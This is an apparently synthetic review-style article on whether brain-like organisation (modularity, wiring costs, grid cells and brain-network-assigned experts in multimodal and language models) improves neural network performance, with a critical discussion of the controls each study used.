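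The two penalties also lead to different kinds of modules. Sheeran and colleagues found that networks with a distance penalty concentrated their weights in a smaller share of connections, and their stronger connections tended to be short. In modular L1 networks, weights were spread more evenly.

These experiments explain how brain-like structure can develop, but they don't show that it improves performance. Sheeran and colleagues present networks that could reach more than 90% accuracy on the choice task, where guessing gives 25%, so their comparison shows how networks that can do the task differ in organisation.

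### Mouse wiring and performance

In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) compared the performance of recurrent networks built using the positions, connections and activity of neurons in mouse visual cortex. They made eleven versions by including some of these features and leaving out others, and trained each version 20 times on three decision tasks.

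Starting with weights based on how the neurons' activity was related improved performance the most. Using the neurons' real positions instead of an artificial grid also helped. The two versions with all the features taken from the mouse performed best overall, scoring between 87% and 99% on the three tasks, while several simpler versions stayed near chance on two of those tasks.

Modularity does not explain these results. One of the two best versions was strongly modular, with a modularity score (Q) between 0.4 and 0.5. The other was much less modular but performed at least as well on every task. A third version, with the mouse positions but ordinary starting weights, was as modular as the first but did poorly on two tasks.

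The researchers also permuted the starting weights so that they no longer matched the neurons' positions. The networks performed about as well as before, even in a harder test that allowed only positive connections. But performance fell when the researchers kept the same units connected and drew new weights from the same overall distribution. Some structure in the mouse weights was therefore useful, but it did not need to match the mouse's spatial layout.

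The benefit of using real neuron positions instead of a grid is better evidence that geometry matters. However, real neurons are spaced less evenly than a grid, so the two versions also differ in their mix of short and long distances. Randomly reassigning the real distances among pairs of units would test whether the arrangement of the mouse's neurons matters beyond this mix.

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that human brain geometry also helped recurrent networks learn. Their ability to predict fMRI activity depended on the brain regions being in their true arrangement. During training, the networks first developed a structure that followed this geometry, then partly lost it as they learned the task. This suggests that a layout can help early in learning but later conflict with the task.

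### Modules that do not specialise

Even if a wiring cost produces structural modules, they may not perform different functions. Béna and Goodman tested this with a recurrent network they had divided into two modules of 25 units. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. If both digits are odd or both are even, the answer is the first digit. Otherwise, it is the second, so the answer for 0 and 3 is 3. They also trained the network to give the other digit, to balance the task.

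The task is well suited to a division of labour because each module can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit from the other: whether the other digit is odd or even.

The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network actually has. For two equal modules, this determines structural modularity:

Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

Q is 0 if every possible connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the modules become separate.

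They measured specialisation in three ways. In probing, they froze the network and trained a classifier to identify each digit from one module's activity. In ablation, they silenced a module and measured how much harder it became to identify each digit. In the correlation test, they kept one digit the same, changed the other, and checked how much a module's activity changed.

For each measure, they scaled the results so that 0 meant no link between a module and a digit and 1 meant a perfect link, then compared each module's scores for the two digits. Suppose a classifier reading one module identifies that module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 80% of the time. Chance is 10%, so the scaled scores are 0.94 and 0.78. If the other module shows the reverse pattern, the network's specialisation is the difference, about 0.17. If the classifier could identify the other digit only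 at chance for both modules, specialisation would be 0.94.

Specialisation was weak on all three measures even with Q above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. At Q = 0.4, the formula gives p = 1/9, which leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. The modules need far fewer to exchange one bit, so information about both digits can spread through the whole network, which helps to explain the weak specialisation.

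An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 units and somewhat different measures. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49. Moderately modular wiring is therefore weak evidence that the modules do different jobs, in a brain or in an artificial network.

In the 2025 experiments, adding connections between the modules made the network more accurate and less modular. The added connections also increased the number of parameters, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of modularity, but they provide no evidence that modular structure improved performance.

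Tighter limits on resources encouraged specialisation. When the modules had separate inputs, specialisation depended mainly on how few connections joined them. When both modules saw both digits, it depended mainly on module size, and the modules specialised when each was too small to recognise both digits alone. The modules specialised less if the two digits were often the same, since recognising one then gave information about the other.

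Specialisation also changed over time. In networks with many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, and a single score for a trained network may not show this drop.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* also found that a task with separate parts may not be enough to make a network separate its functions. Recurrent networks that had to remember two independent things mixed them together until training penalised shared information between two groups of units. The groups then took on different functions before their connections became separate, so structural modules need not come first.

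### Specialisation through competition

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, encouraged specialisation by making groups of units compete. They divided a layer into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest activity stays on, and the rest are set to zero. The loss is

L_total = L_task + 0.1 × [average of H(q) − H(q̄)]

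For one image, q is each group's share of the choice, based on its activity, and q̄ is the average of these shares over a batch of images. H is entropy, which is low if one group dominates and high if the shares are equal. The loss therefore favours one dominant group for each image but roughly equal use of the groups overall. It contains no information about which classes belong together.

The researchers compared this method with an ordinary network and with one trained to cluster its connections within groups. The table gives results for the layer they studied most, using 100 ImageNet classes. Class information measures how much information the most active group provides about an image's class, with a maximum of 1.39 for four groups. For the last two columns, the researchers ran a separate test in which they silenced one group at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on classes that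 mainly used that group and on all other classes.

| Network | Accuracy | Class information | Loss on the group's own classes | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 32.2 points | 21.6 points |
| Clustered connections | 57.7% | 0.049 | 37.4 points | 15.5 points |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 | 22.4 points | 11.4 points |

The information measure showed almost no specialisation from clustering the connections, much as Béna and Goodman would predict, but a lot from competition. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, used the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

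The silencing test gave a different result. With competition, the loss was 11.0 points greater for a group's own classes than for other classes, almost the same as the 10.6 points in the ordinary network. In the next layer, the difference was 18.2 points with competition and 6.8 in the ordinary network. The clustered network had the largest difference in the first of these layers, but two or three of its groups handled most of the classes. Whether a network counts as functionally modular can therefore depend on the measure.

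Competition did not consistently change accuracy. It lowered accuracy by about one point in the main experiment, raised a ResNet-18's by 0.8 points, and raised or lowered a small vision transformer's by 0.4 points, depending on the layer. But the competitive networks achieved similar accuracy with fewer active units, because they kept only one group in the layer active for each image.

The researchers also trained networks with the same extra loss but left every group on. The groups still came to favour different classes, but they worked poorly when the researchers later allowed only one to be active. Training under the limit made the groups usable on their own. The study didn't compare these groups with brain data. A later section covers models whose designers assign such groups, called experts, to particular brain networks.

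### Comparing ways to meet the same limit

A limit on resources is a confound if it produces both a brain-like layout and the efficiency that researchers attribute to that layout. For example, penalising connections can make a network modular and also reduce the computation needed to run it. The modular network will look more efficient than an unpenalised one, even if the modules contribute nothing and the reduction comes entirely from having fewer connections.

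To separate the effect of a resource limit from the effect of brain-like organisation, researchers would have to keep the limit fixed and vary how the network meets it. They could compare the final performance of a network trained with a penalty on connection length against that of an ordinary network pruned to the same number of connections, a smaller network trained from scratch and one trained with L1 regularisation. They would need to tune each method equally well.

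Another useful control would keep the distance penalty but scramble the distances, giving each pair of units a value drawn at random from the original set. Some connections would still be penalised more than others, but the penalties would no longer correspond to positions in a box. In real space, two units close to a third must also be fairly close to each other, so tightly connected groups can form with small penalties. Scrambling removes this advantage. If the scrambled network performed as well as the original with the same number of connections, the spatial layout would probably be a side effect of the resource limit.

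The result could also depend on which resource is limited. If it is total wire length, a network trained to keep its wiring short has an obvious advantage. If it is the number of connections, penalising long ones may only restrict which connections the network can use. Similarly, in the fly model, the real circuit did well for the amount of wiring it used, but some rewired versions were more accurate when they could use more.

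When a network runs on an ordinary GPU, the distance between two units on an imaginary sheet doesn't affect how much time or energy the network uses. Pruning the network or using a smaller one may therefore save as much without a map. The case for a brain-like layout is stronger for neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on networks of neurons. Béna and Goodman note that these chips have limits on energy and communication similar to the brain's. Keeping most connections short on such a chip could leave room for a larger network within the same power limit.

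## Grid cells in networks trained to track position

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that each fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. In 2018, two groups reported similar units in networks trained to track their position. These units seemed to appear simply because the networks learned the right task, whereas the brain-like layouts in the previous section came from limits or penalties that researchers added to training. Later experiments showed that most networks learn this task without grid-like units, and that the units depend heavily on the form in which the network has to output its position. The resemblance here is in what single units respond to, not in how well a whole network predicts brain activity.

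### What grid cells do

Path integration means working out your position from your own movements. Someone who walks three metres east and four metres north with their eyes closed can tell that the starting point is five metres away. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* (2026) explains that grid cells keep tracking an animal's position in complete darkness, which is why many neuroscientists think these cells support path integration.

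If we mark every place where one grid cell fires, the marks form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted by different amounts. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why this arrangement suits path integration. If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next cell to fire is the one whose lattice lies one step further north. This rule works wherever the animal starts. One module can't distinguish two places that are exactly one lattice spacing apart, but several modules with different spacings usually can. Three modules of 100 cells each, with one cell active per module, have 100³ = 1,000,000 possible combinations.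 If each of the 300 cells marked a single place instead, they could mark only 300.

Mice with disrupted grid cells were worse at tasks that require path integration, which supports a link between the two. But peer reviewers pointed out that such experiments can be interpreted in other ways, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone down their description of this evidence.

### The 2018 networks

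In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained recurrent networks to take a series of movements and output the resulting x and y coordinates. Some units developed grid-like maps, while others responded along bands or near the walls. However, many of the grids were square, unlike the triangular lattices in the brain.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to report its position through artificial place cells. Real place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in particular places. The layer just before the network's output had 512 units, and dropout randomly silenced half of them at each time step during training. After a 15-second path, the trained network's average error was 16 cm, compared with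 91 cm before training. The researchers classed 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) as grid-like. They found similar proportions when they repeated the training 100 times, but no grid-like units without dropout or a similar form of regularisation.

They then tested whether these units helped with navigation. They built the network into an agent that learned by trial and error to find a goal in a virtual arena. A second network chose the agent's movements, using the 512-unit layer's current activity and a stored copy of its activity from the last visit to the goal. Banino and colleagues report four tests:

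- When they replaced the stored goal activity with the activity for a random place, the agent went straight there and circled the missing goal.
- When they withheld the goal activity, the agent did much worse.
- They could read the distance and direction to the goal from the second network more accurately than in a control agent that used place cells.
- Silencing the most grid-like units in the goal activity harmed navigation more than silencing units that were not grid-like.

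In mazes with several rooms, the agent also reached the goal more often than the control agents and an expert human player. It handled larger mazes without further training and took new shortcuts when doors opened.

The first three tests show that the layer contained useful information about position, but not that its grid pattern mattered. The silencing test is stronger evidence that it did, because it compares grid-like units with others in the same network. But *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) found that Banino and colleagues' units scored no higher on a standard measure of grid-likeness than smoothed random noise. The silenced units may have been useful for some other reason, such as carrying more information about position. A better control would give the same agent an equally accurate path-integrating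 network without grid-like units.

### Most networks learned the task without grid cells

Networks often learn to track position without developing grid cells. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, varying the type of recurrent network, the activation function, the training method and how the network had to report its position. Most learned the task, defined as an average error below 10 cm, but fewer than 10% of those had even one possible grid cell.

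To identify possible grid cells, the researchers used a grid score. They made a map of where each unit was active and compared the map with shifted copies of itself, which brings out any repeating pattern. They then rotated the result and measured how well it matched the unrotated version:

grid score = (r₆₀ + r₁₂₀) / 2 − (r₃₀ + r₉₀ + r₁₅₀) / 3

Here r₆₀ is the correlation after a rotation of 60 degrees, and so on. A triangular lattice looks the same after a 60-degree rotation but not after a 30-degree one. If the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees are 0.8 and those at 30, 90 and 150 degrees are −0.1, the score is 0.9. Schaeffer and colleagues counted units with scores above 0.8, while earlier modelling papers had used thresholds of 0.3 or 0.37. The stricter threshold lowers the count, but they found that many units above the old thresholds looked nothing like grid cells, and even some units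 with scores above 1 did not look like them.

The 10% figure depends on the mix of settings tested. It is probably not too low, though, because Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells in earlier papers.

The form of the output, called the readout, largely decided whether grid-like units appeared:

| Readout | What the network had to report | Grid-like units |
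|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | x and y coordinates | No |
| Polar | Distance and direction | No |
| Gaussian | Activity of artificial place cells, each strongest at one spot and fading with distance | No |
| Difference of Gaussians | The same, minus a second, wider bump | Very rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes | The same, with the two bumps rescaled before subtraction | In some networks |

The researchers also looked for square lattices like those of Cueva and Wei, which the grid score would miss. They found square or hexagonal lattices only with the last kind of readout and close variants of it.

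### How the readout produces a lattice

The successful readout consists of 512 artificial place cells scattered over an arena 2.2 metres square. For each cell, the researcher calculates a target, which is the activity that the network should report:

1. Start with a narrow bump, exp(−d² / 2σ_E²), where d is the distance from the animal to the cell's own spot and σ_E sets the bump's width.
2. Make a second bump with a larger width, σ_I, usually about twice σ_E.
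3. Rescale each kind of bump so that its values add up to 1 over all the cells. A bump that is twice as wide covers four times the area, so it ends up about a quarter as tall.
4. Subtract the wide bump from the narrow one.

Away from the walls, the result is roughly proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ_E²) − ¼ × exp(−d² / 2σ_I²)

With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the target has a positive centre surrounded by a negative ring. It is 0.75 at the cell's own spot, reaches zero about 23 cm away, and falls to about −0.07 at 30 cm before returning towards zero. Without the rescaling step, both bumps would be equally tall and would cancel at the centre. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three earlier papers described the target without rescaling but used code that included it. When Schaeffer's team trained networks on the target as described, no grids appeared.

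The ring matters because it gives the targets a preferred scale. We can describe any pattern of activity over the arena as a sum of waves, and these targets contain a wave of frequency k with a strength proportional to

exp(−σ_E²k² / 2) − exp(−σ_I²k² / 2)

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. For completely flat activity, k is zero and the two terms cancel. For very short waves, both terms are close to zero. The strength therefore peaks in between, at a wavelength of about 78 cm for widths of 12 and 24 cm, if we ignore the walls. With a single Gaussian there is nothing to subtract, so flat activity is strongest and no wavelength stands out.

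According to the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, a network reproduces such targets most efficiently if its hidden units carry the strongest waves. Waves in every direction are equally strong, so a unit could combine them in many ways. Two waves at right angles make a square grid, and three at 60 degrees to each other make a triangular one. The theory predicts that units will tend to form the triangular pattern if their activity can't be negative. One intuition is that three waves at 60 degrees, each ranging from −1 to 1, add up to between −1.5 and 3, while two at right angles add up to between −2 and 2. The triangular pattern has higher peaks and shallower troughs, so it loses less when a unit can't go below zero.

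This explains why the readout controls the size of the grid. Doubling both widths doubles the preferred wavelength, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that grid spacing rose steadily with the width of the targets. Almost every network had only one typical spacing, whereas an animal's grid cells have several.

Real place cells don't have a negative ring, and many fire in several spots of different sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues took the settings that had worked best and gave the artificial place cells several spots and a range of widths. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grid cells disappeared. This is strong evidence that grid cells aren't necessary for good performance on this task.

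### The reply and the dispute over robustness

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that grid cells appear exactly when their theory predicts they will. They had published that theory in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), three years before the criticism.

The 2023 version tested the theory on three architectures. All three developed square grids when the targets were broad single bumps, irregular patterns when the targets had a negative ring, and triangular grids when the targets had a negative ring and the network's activity or weights were non-negative. One of the three was a simple feedforward network that received place-cell activity as input and did no path integration. Its grids support the theory, but also the critics' view that the grids come mainly from the targets.

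Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, made this argument and added that the special targets don't improve path integration. They also disputed how reliable the theory is. Among networks trained on difference-of-Gaussians targets with settings where the theory predicts grids, only one run in 1,086 scored better than the networks trained on the rescaled targets, and two repeats of that run from different starting weights scored poorly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a target width of 12 cm worked well but that grids were much rarer at 11 or 13 cm. Sorscher and colleagues found grids throughout that range with larger networks, but when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their own test with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, the grids were again sensitive to width.

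Sorscher and colleagues had also released code that produced square lattices from ordinary Gaussian targets. The critics found that the lattices depended on heavy dropout and particular training settings. Without the dropout, they disappeared, but the network tracked position just as well.

Dorrell and Whittington don't think that needing particular settings discredits a model, since the brain might use those settings. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about why animals have grid cells, but it doesn't support the claim that grid cells make artificial networks better at path integration, because networks with other settings do equally well without grid cells.

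A network also doesn't need grid cells to get a high brain-alignment score. In an earlier study, networks trained with these special targets predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice did, although Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in such networks. Across five architectures, networks with higher-dimensional activity scored higher, perhaps because they gave the regression more features to use, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

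### Which objectives yield grid cells

Since then, researchers have looked for objectives that produce grid cells without specially shaped targets. Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best way to represent position under different requirements, with activity limited in size and never negative. They varied whether the code had to support path integration and whether the objective was linear or nonlinear. A linear objective keeps rewarding the code for separating places that are already easy to tell apart. A nonlinear one stops doing so and concentrates on places that are still easily confused, which favours codes that identify each place by a combination of cells. With few neurons, the best codes were:

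| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one firing spot | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several firing spots | Several modules of grid cells |

With more neurons than places to distinguish, ordinary place cells were best in all four cases.

Models that use difference-of-Gaussians targets without path integration produce triangular lattices, but the lattices' orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, a pattern that neuroscientists haven't found in animals. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in a real grid-cell module.

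But the grid cells in a trained network may not do the path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard recurrent networks in which units that respond along bands did most of the integration, and the networks could track position without their grid cells. A later analysis found that these networks split two-dimensional movement into separate one-dimensional problems, and that grid cells formed from the bands because the training objective rewarded them. The brain seems instead to update its grid using cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement.

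Another approach requires equal distances in space to produce equal differences in activity, at least between nearby places:

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s × ‖Δx‖

where g(x) is the network's activity at position x, Δx is a small movement and s is a constant. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) builds this into how the network processes movement, and reports triangular grids in several types of recurrent network. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) describes the link between grid cells and path integration in early models as weak, and reports that adding this requirement gives cleaner grids, with one model reaching 100% grid-like units. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* (2025) takes a mathematical route, showing that a code for sequences of movement produces a triangular lattice, with as few as seven cells.

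*Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) describes a network that path-integrates without grid cells, and concludes that networks need additional tasks or constraints to develop them. No model has yet produced all the main features of real grid cells from a single objective.

### Capacity and generalisation

Most of these experiments don't test the situations in which a grid code should be most useful. To locate an animal to within 10 cm in an arena 2.2 metres square, a network needs to distinguish about 22 × 22 = 484 places. Schaeffer and colleagues' networks had 1,024 hidden units, enough to use a separate unit for each place. By Dorrell and Whittington's calculation, grid cells have no advantage under these conditions. One theory is that hard tasks force networks towards similar solutions, but this task may be too easy for that theory to apply.

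Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that grid cells may appear more reliably if a network also has to represent a very large range of positions and correct errors caused by noise. On such a task, a network with grid cells might outperform one without them, even though the two are equally accurate in a small arena.

The evidence on generalisation is mixed. Banino and colleagues' agent coped with larger mazes, but their original path-integration network usually stopped updating its position at the old boundary when Sorscher and colleagues removed a wall of the training arena. Occasional visual information about its position may have helped the agent in the larger mazes. Sorscher and colleagues' own networks could keep tracking position outside the arena. Penalising large weights improved their accuracy there, while grid scores depended mainly on whether activity could be negative. Good generalisation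 and grid-like units may therefore have separate causes.

To test whether grid cells improve performance, researchers could train small networks to track position in a large arena from noisy movement signals, using some objectives that produce grid cells and others that don't. They could then pair networks with and without grid cells that were equally accurate in the training arena, and compare them on longer paths, with more noise and in larger spaces.

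## Experts assigned to brain networks in multimodal models

Designers can also copy the brain's division of labour directly, by building a model from several parts and giving each part the role of one brain network. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, did this with Brain-MoE, which adds seven small parts to models that process video, sound and text. These parts improved accuracy more than randomly initialised parts of the same size did. But the random parts missed a stage of training, so the comparison can't show that the brain's divisions made the difference. A study of an earlier language model, Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, had a better control and found that dividing the model by type of thinking worked better than dividing it randomly. Neither study compared the brain's divisions with another sensible way of dividing a model.

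### Mixtures of experts and low-rank adapters

In an ordinary transformer, every part of a layer processes every token. In a mixture of experts, a layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router, or gate, selects which ones to use. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examines Command A+, which has 128 experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. It uses only 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters at a time. Designers don't usually choose what each expert specialises in, and the specialisations develop during training.

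Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. Developers leave a layer's weights, W, frozen and add a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

output = Wh + s × BAh

Here h is the layer's input and s is a fixed scale. A reduces the input to a few numbers, and B turns them into a full-sized correction. The rank is how many numbers A produces. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-4 adapter holds 32,768, or 0.2% as many. Roughly, A determines which features of the input the adapter uses, and B determines how the adapter changes the output.

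Brain-MoE's experts are seven rank-4 adapters, one for each of the standard cortical networks that Chen and colleagues compared with attention heads. They sit beside the attention calculations in eight layers just past the middle of a frozen model:

output = Wh + 4 × Σ g_k B_k A_k h

The gate gives expert k the weight g_k, and the seven weights sum to 1. All the experts contribute to every answer, so Brain-MoE doesn't save computation the way Command A+ does. The gate sets the weights using the model's current activity and a "brain prior", a prediction of how strongly each cortical network would respond to the same input. The researchers fitted a readout to fMRI data beforehand, and it computes this prediction from the model's activity, so the model can answer questions without new brain scans.

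### Questions labelled by brain network

The labels come from fMRI recordings of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. Zhang and colleagues cut the episodes into 8-second clips and averaged the activity in each network across the viewers. For each clip they calculated

z_k = (activity of network k − its average over the half-episode) / its standard deviation

and labelled the clip with the network that had the highest z. This standardisation changes the labels a great deal. Without it, the limbic network would have come top in only 59 of the clips they used, and with it, 323. A label therefore means that a network was unusually active by its own standards, and some other network may have been more active in absolute terms.

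Next, an AI model called Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus wrote a four-choice question about each clip. It was instructed to make the answer depend on the ability associated with the clip's network. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, checked that each question had exactly one correct answer and that the clip supported it. This left 2,362 questions.

The labels are noisy. When the researchers derived labels separately from two pairs of viewers, the two sets agreed on 35% of clips, compared with about 14% by chance. When they derived labels from each viewer alone, all the viewers' labels matched on only 6% of clips.

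### Training and results

In the first training stage, each expert learns only from its own network's questions. The model samples four answers to each question, and training rewards the correct ones and also directly raises the probability of the right answer. In the second stage, the researchers adapt the experts to a public benchmark by training on half of its questions. They freeze A and train only B and the gate, so each expert still extracts the features it learned to extract in the first stage.

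Zhang and colleagues compared the result with the frozen model alone and with "random experts". The random experts had the same size and second stage but skipped the first stage, so A kept its random starting values. Their gate also received a shuffled brain prior.

The researchers used three base models: Ming-flash-omni-2.0 (about 100 billion parameters), Qwen3-Omni (30 billion) and MiniCPM-o 4.5 (9 billion). The table shows results averaged over the three, with gains in percentage points.

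| Benchmark | Material | Test questions | Frozen models | Gain with random experts | Gain with brain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU-Pro | Harder audio questions | 2,203 | 56.9% | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| OmniBench | Images with sound | 571 | 56.6% | 4.9 | 9.4 |
| MMAU | Audio | 490 | 66.5% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| MuChoMusic | Music | 425 | 77.6% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 | Video with sound | 179 | 84.2% | 1.1 | 2.2 |

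Across the 15 pairs of model and benchmark, the brain experts scored an average of 6.42 points higher than the frozen models and 3.26 points higher than the random experts. They beat the random experts in 14 pairs and tied in the other. Nine of these differences were individually significant, and six remained so after correction for multiple tests. The average advantage was larger than in any of 100,000 random rearrangements of the results. On MiniCPM, the researchers repeated the second stage with different random seeds on four benchmarks, and the brain experts scored higher in all 12 runs. The advantage over random experts is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though these results don't show what causes it.

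About half of the gain over the frozen models does not depend on the first stage, because random experts also gained 3.16 points. The frozen models had no training on the benchmarks, so any reasonable adapter was likely to bring some improvement. The researchers also tested on modified versions of some benchmarks. For MUSIC-AVQA, they used only 350 of 10,819 questions and took the incorrect answer options from the answers to other questions.

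Gains were smaller where the frozen model was already accurate. Across the 15 pairs, the frozen model's accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.82 with the gain over the frozen model and −0.80 with the gain over random experts. Easy benchmarks account for much of this pattern, because a model that already answers 84% of questions correctly has little room to improve. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen3-Omni, the most accurate of the three models, gained the most over its frozen version (7.3 points, compared with 5.6 for Ming, the least accurate) but the least over random experts (2.6 points, compared with 3.9 for Ming). With only three models, it is hard to know whether better models would benefit less from the first stage.

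### What the random experts missed

The random experts aren't a matched control for brain organisation, because the brain experts had already been trained to answer multiple-choice questions about video and sound, and the benchmarks test much the same skill. On MiniCPM, this first stage of training raised accuracy by 3.24 points on 709 held-out *Friends* questions, without any training on a public benchmark. General training in question answering could therefore explain some or all of the brain experts' advantage.

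The first stage may also have transferred knowledge from another AI model. It was a form of distillation, because Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus supplied both the questions and the correct answers. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus is from the same family as Qwen3-Omni, one of the base models.

Freezing A put the random experts at a further disadvantage. They received only random combinations of the model's activity, while the brain experts received combinations that earlier training had selected. The brain experts also started the second stage with a trained B, while the random experts started with B at zero. In a preliminary comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained A and B together in the second stage, as engineers normally do with LoRA, and the brain experts no longer beat the random ones. The researchers chose to freeze A partly for this reason and give no figures for the alternative. If random experts can do as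 well as brain experts when A is also trained, an engineer who fine-tunes adapters in the usual way may gain nothing from the brain-labelled stage.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a version of Brain-MoE on the same questions with shuffled network labels, and they acknowledge that without this comparison they can't separate the effect of the division into networks from the effect of the extra training. Shuffling the labels after the questions had been written would give each expert a random mixture to practise on, which would test whether the grouping helps. Shuffling them before the questions were written would still give each expert its own type of question, but the type would no longer depend on how viewers' brains had responded to the clip. If this second version worked equally well, the benefit would come from the instruction to write questions about seven different abilities, and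 the fMRI recordings would be unnecessary.

An even simpler comparison would be a single rank-28 adapter, which has the same number of weights as seven rank-4 experts. Training it on all 2,362 questions would show whether dividing the questions among experts helps.

### The routing controls

Zhang and colleagues tested whether it matters which expert handles which question. They added a separate routing network to the brain-trained experts. It learned to predict each cortical network's activity from the clip and then picked a single expert. In the "rotated" control, they shifted the seven activity values by two places, so each expert received another network's value. In the "uniform" control, they made all seven values equal. The table gives accuracy on the *Friends* questions.

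| Routing | MiniCPM | Qwen3-Omni | Ming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 53.2% | 75.7% | 63.6% |
| Rotated | 51.7% | 73.6% | 62.9% |
| Uniform | 51.3% | 74.6% | 62.3% |

Real routing did significantly better than uniform routing on all three models. It also did significantly better than rotated routing on every model except Ming, where the difference could easily be chance. On MiniCPM, the researchers also tried 20 random assignments of networks to experts, and the real assignment scored 0.93 points higher than the best of them.

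These results suggest that an expert does best on the kind of question it was trained on, which we would expect from any grouping whose groups differ. The experts were also tested on the same questions they had trained on. Even a random division might therefore show an advantage, because each expert could have memorised some of its answers. All three versions scored well below the frozen models, which reached 65.9%, 82.1% and 73.7% on the same questions. The researchers use the scores in this test only to compare the versions with each other.

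On the public benchmarks, the brain prior made little difference. In five of the 15 pairs, the researchers kept the brain-trained experts but shuffled the prior, so that the gate received each predicted brain response under the wrong network's name. The average advantage over random experts was 4.8 points with the correct prior and 4.6 with the shuffled one. The gate can learn to ignore an unhelpful prior, so this doesn't prove that routing is unimportant. But nearly all of the benefit came from the first stage of training.

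In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues set to zero the features in each base model's activity that best tracked the seven brain networks. As a control, they did the same with other features that were about as active on average. In Qwen3-Omni, removing 98 brain-related features lowered accuracy on OmniBench from 61.3% to 51.7%, while removing the control features lowered it only to 60.8%. However, the extra loss in accuracy averaged only about half a point across the other four benchmarks, and was close to zero in the other two models. Across seven multimodal models, they also found no significant correlation between brain alignment and general capability (r = 0.29, p = 0.54), though seven models are too few to rule one out.

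### Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, included a version with randomly grouped training examples, the control that Brain-MoE lacks. Their language model, MiCRo, has four experts:

- **Language**, after the brain's language network.
- **Logic**, after the multiple demand network, which responds to difficult tasks of many kinds.
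- **Social**, after the theory of mind network, which people use to reason about what others think and feel.
- **World**, after the default mode network, which is active in memory and imagination and links events over long periods.

The model learns from text alone and uses no brain recordings. The researchers started with two small pretrained models, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, and made four copies of every layer. A router sends each token to one copy, so MiCRo uses about as many parameters per token as the original model, though it has to store far more. Training has three stages:

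1. The experts learn from 3,055 worked examples of reasoning. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the reasoning steps for nearly two-thirds of them, and GPT-4o assigned each phrase to one of the four experts.
2. The experts stay fixed while the router learns, from the same examples, which expert to use.
3. The whole model trains on 939,000 examples of instructions and responses, without any labels for the experts.

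The experts kept their specialities through the third stage, although it used about 300 times as many examples as the first.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared MiCRo with an ordinary model without experts and with a version of MiCRo whose first stage sent each sentence to a random expert. All three models were trained on the same examples. The table gives their average scores on six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

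| Version | OLMo | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Experts with random sentences | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| Experts with cognitive domains | 38.7 | 36.3 |
| The same, minus the least relevant expert | 39.2 | 37.4 |

Grouping by cognitive domain beat random grouping by 1.1 points with OLMo and 2.7 with Llama. Extra training can't explain this, because both versions had the same amount. But with Llama, most of the difference arose because random grouping scored 2.2 points below the ordinary model. Cognitive grouping scored only 0.5 points above the ordinary model and beat it on just two of the six benchmarks. With OLMo, it beat the ordinary model on all six, by small margins.

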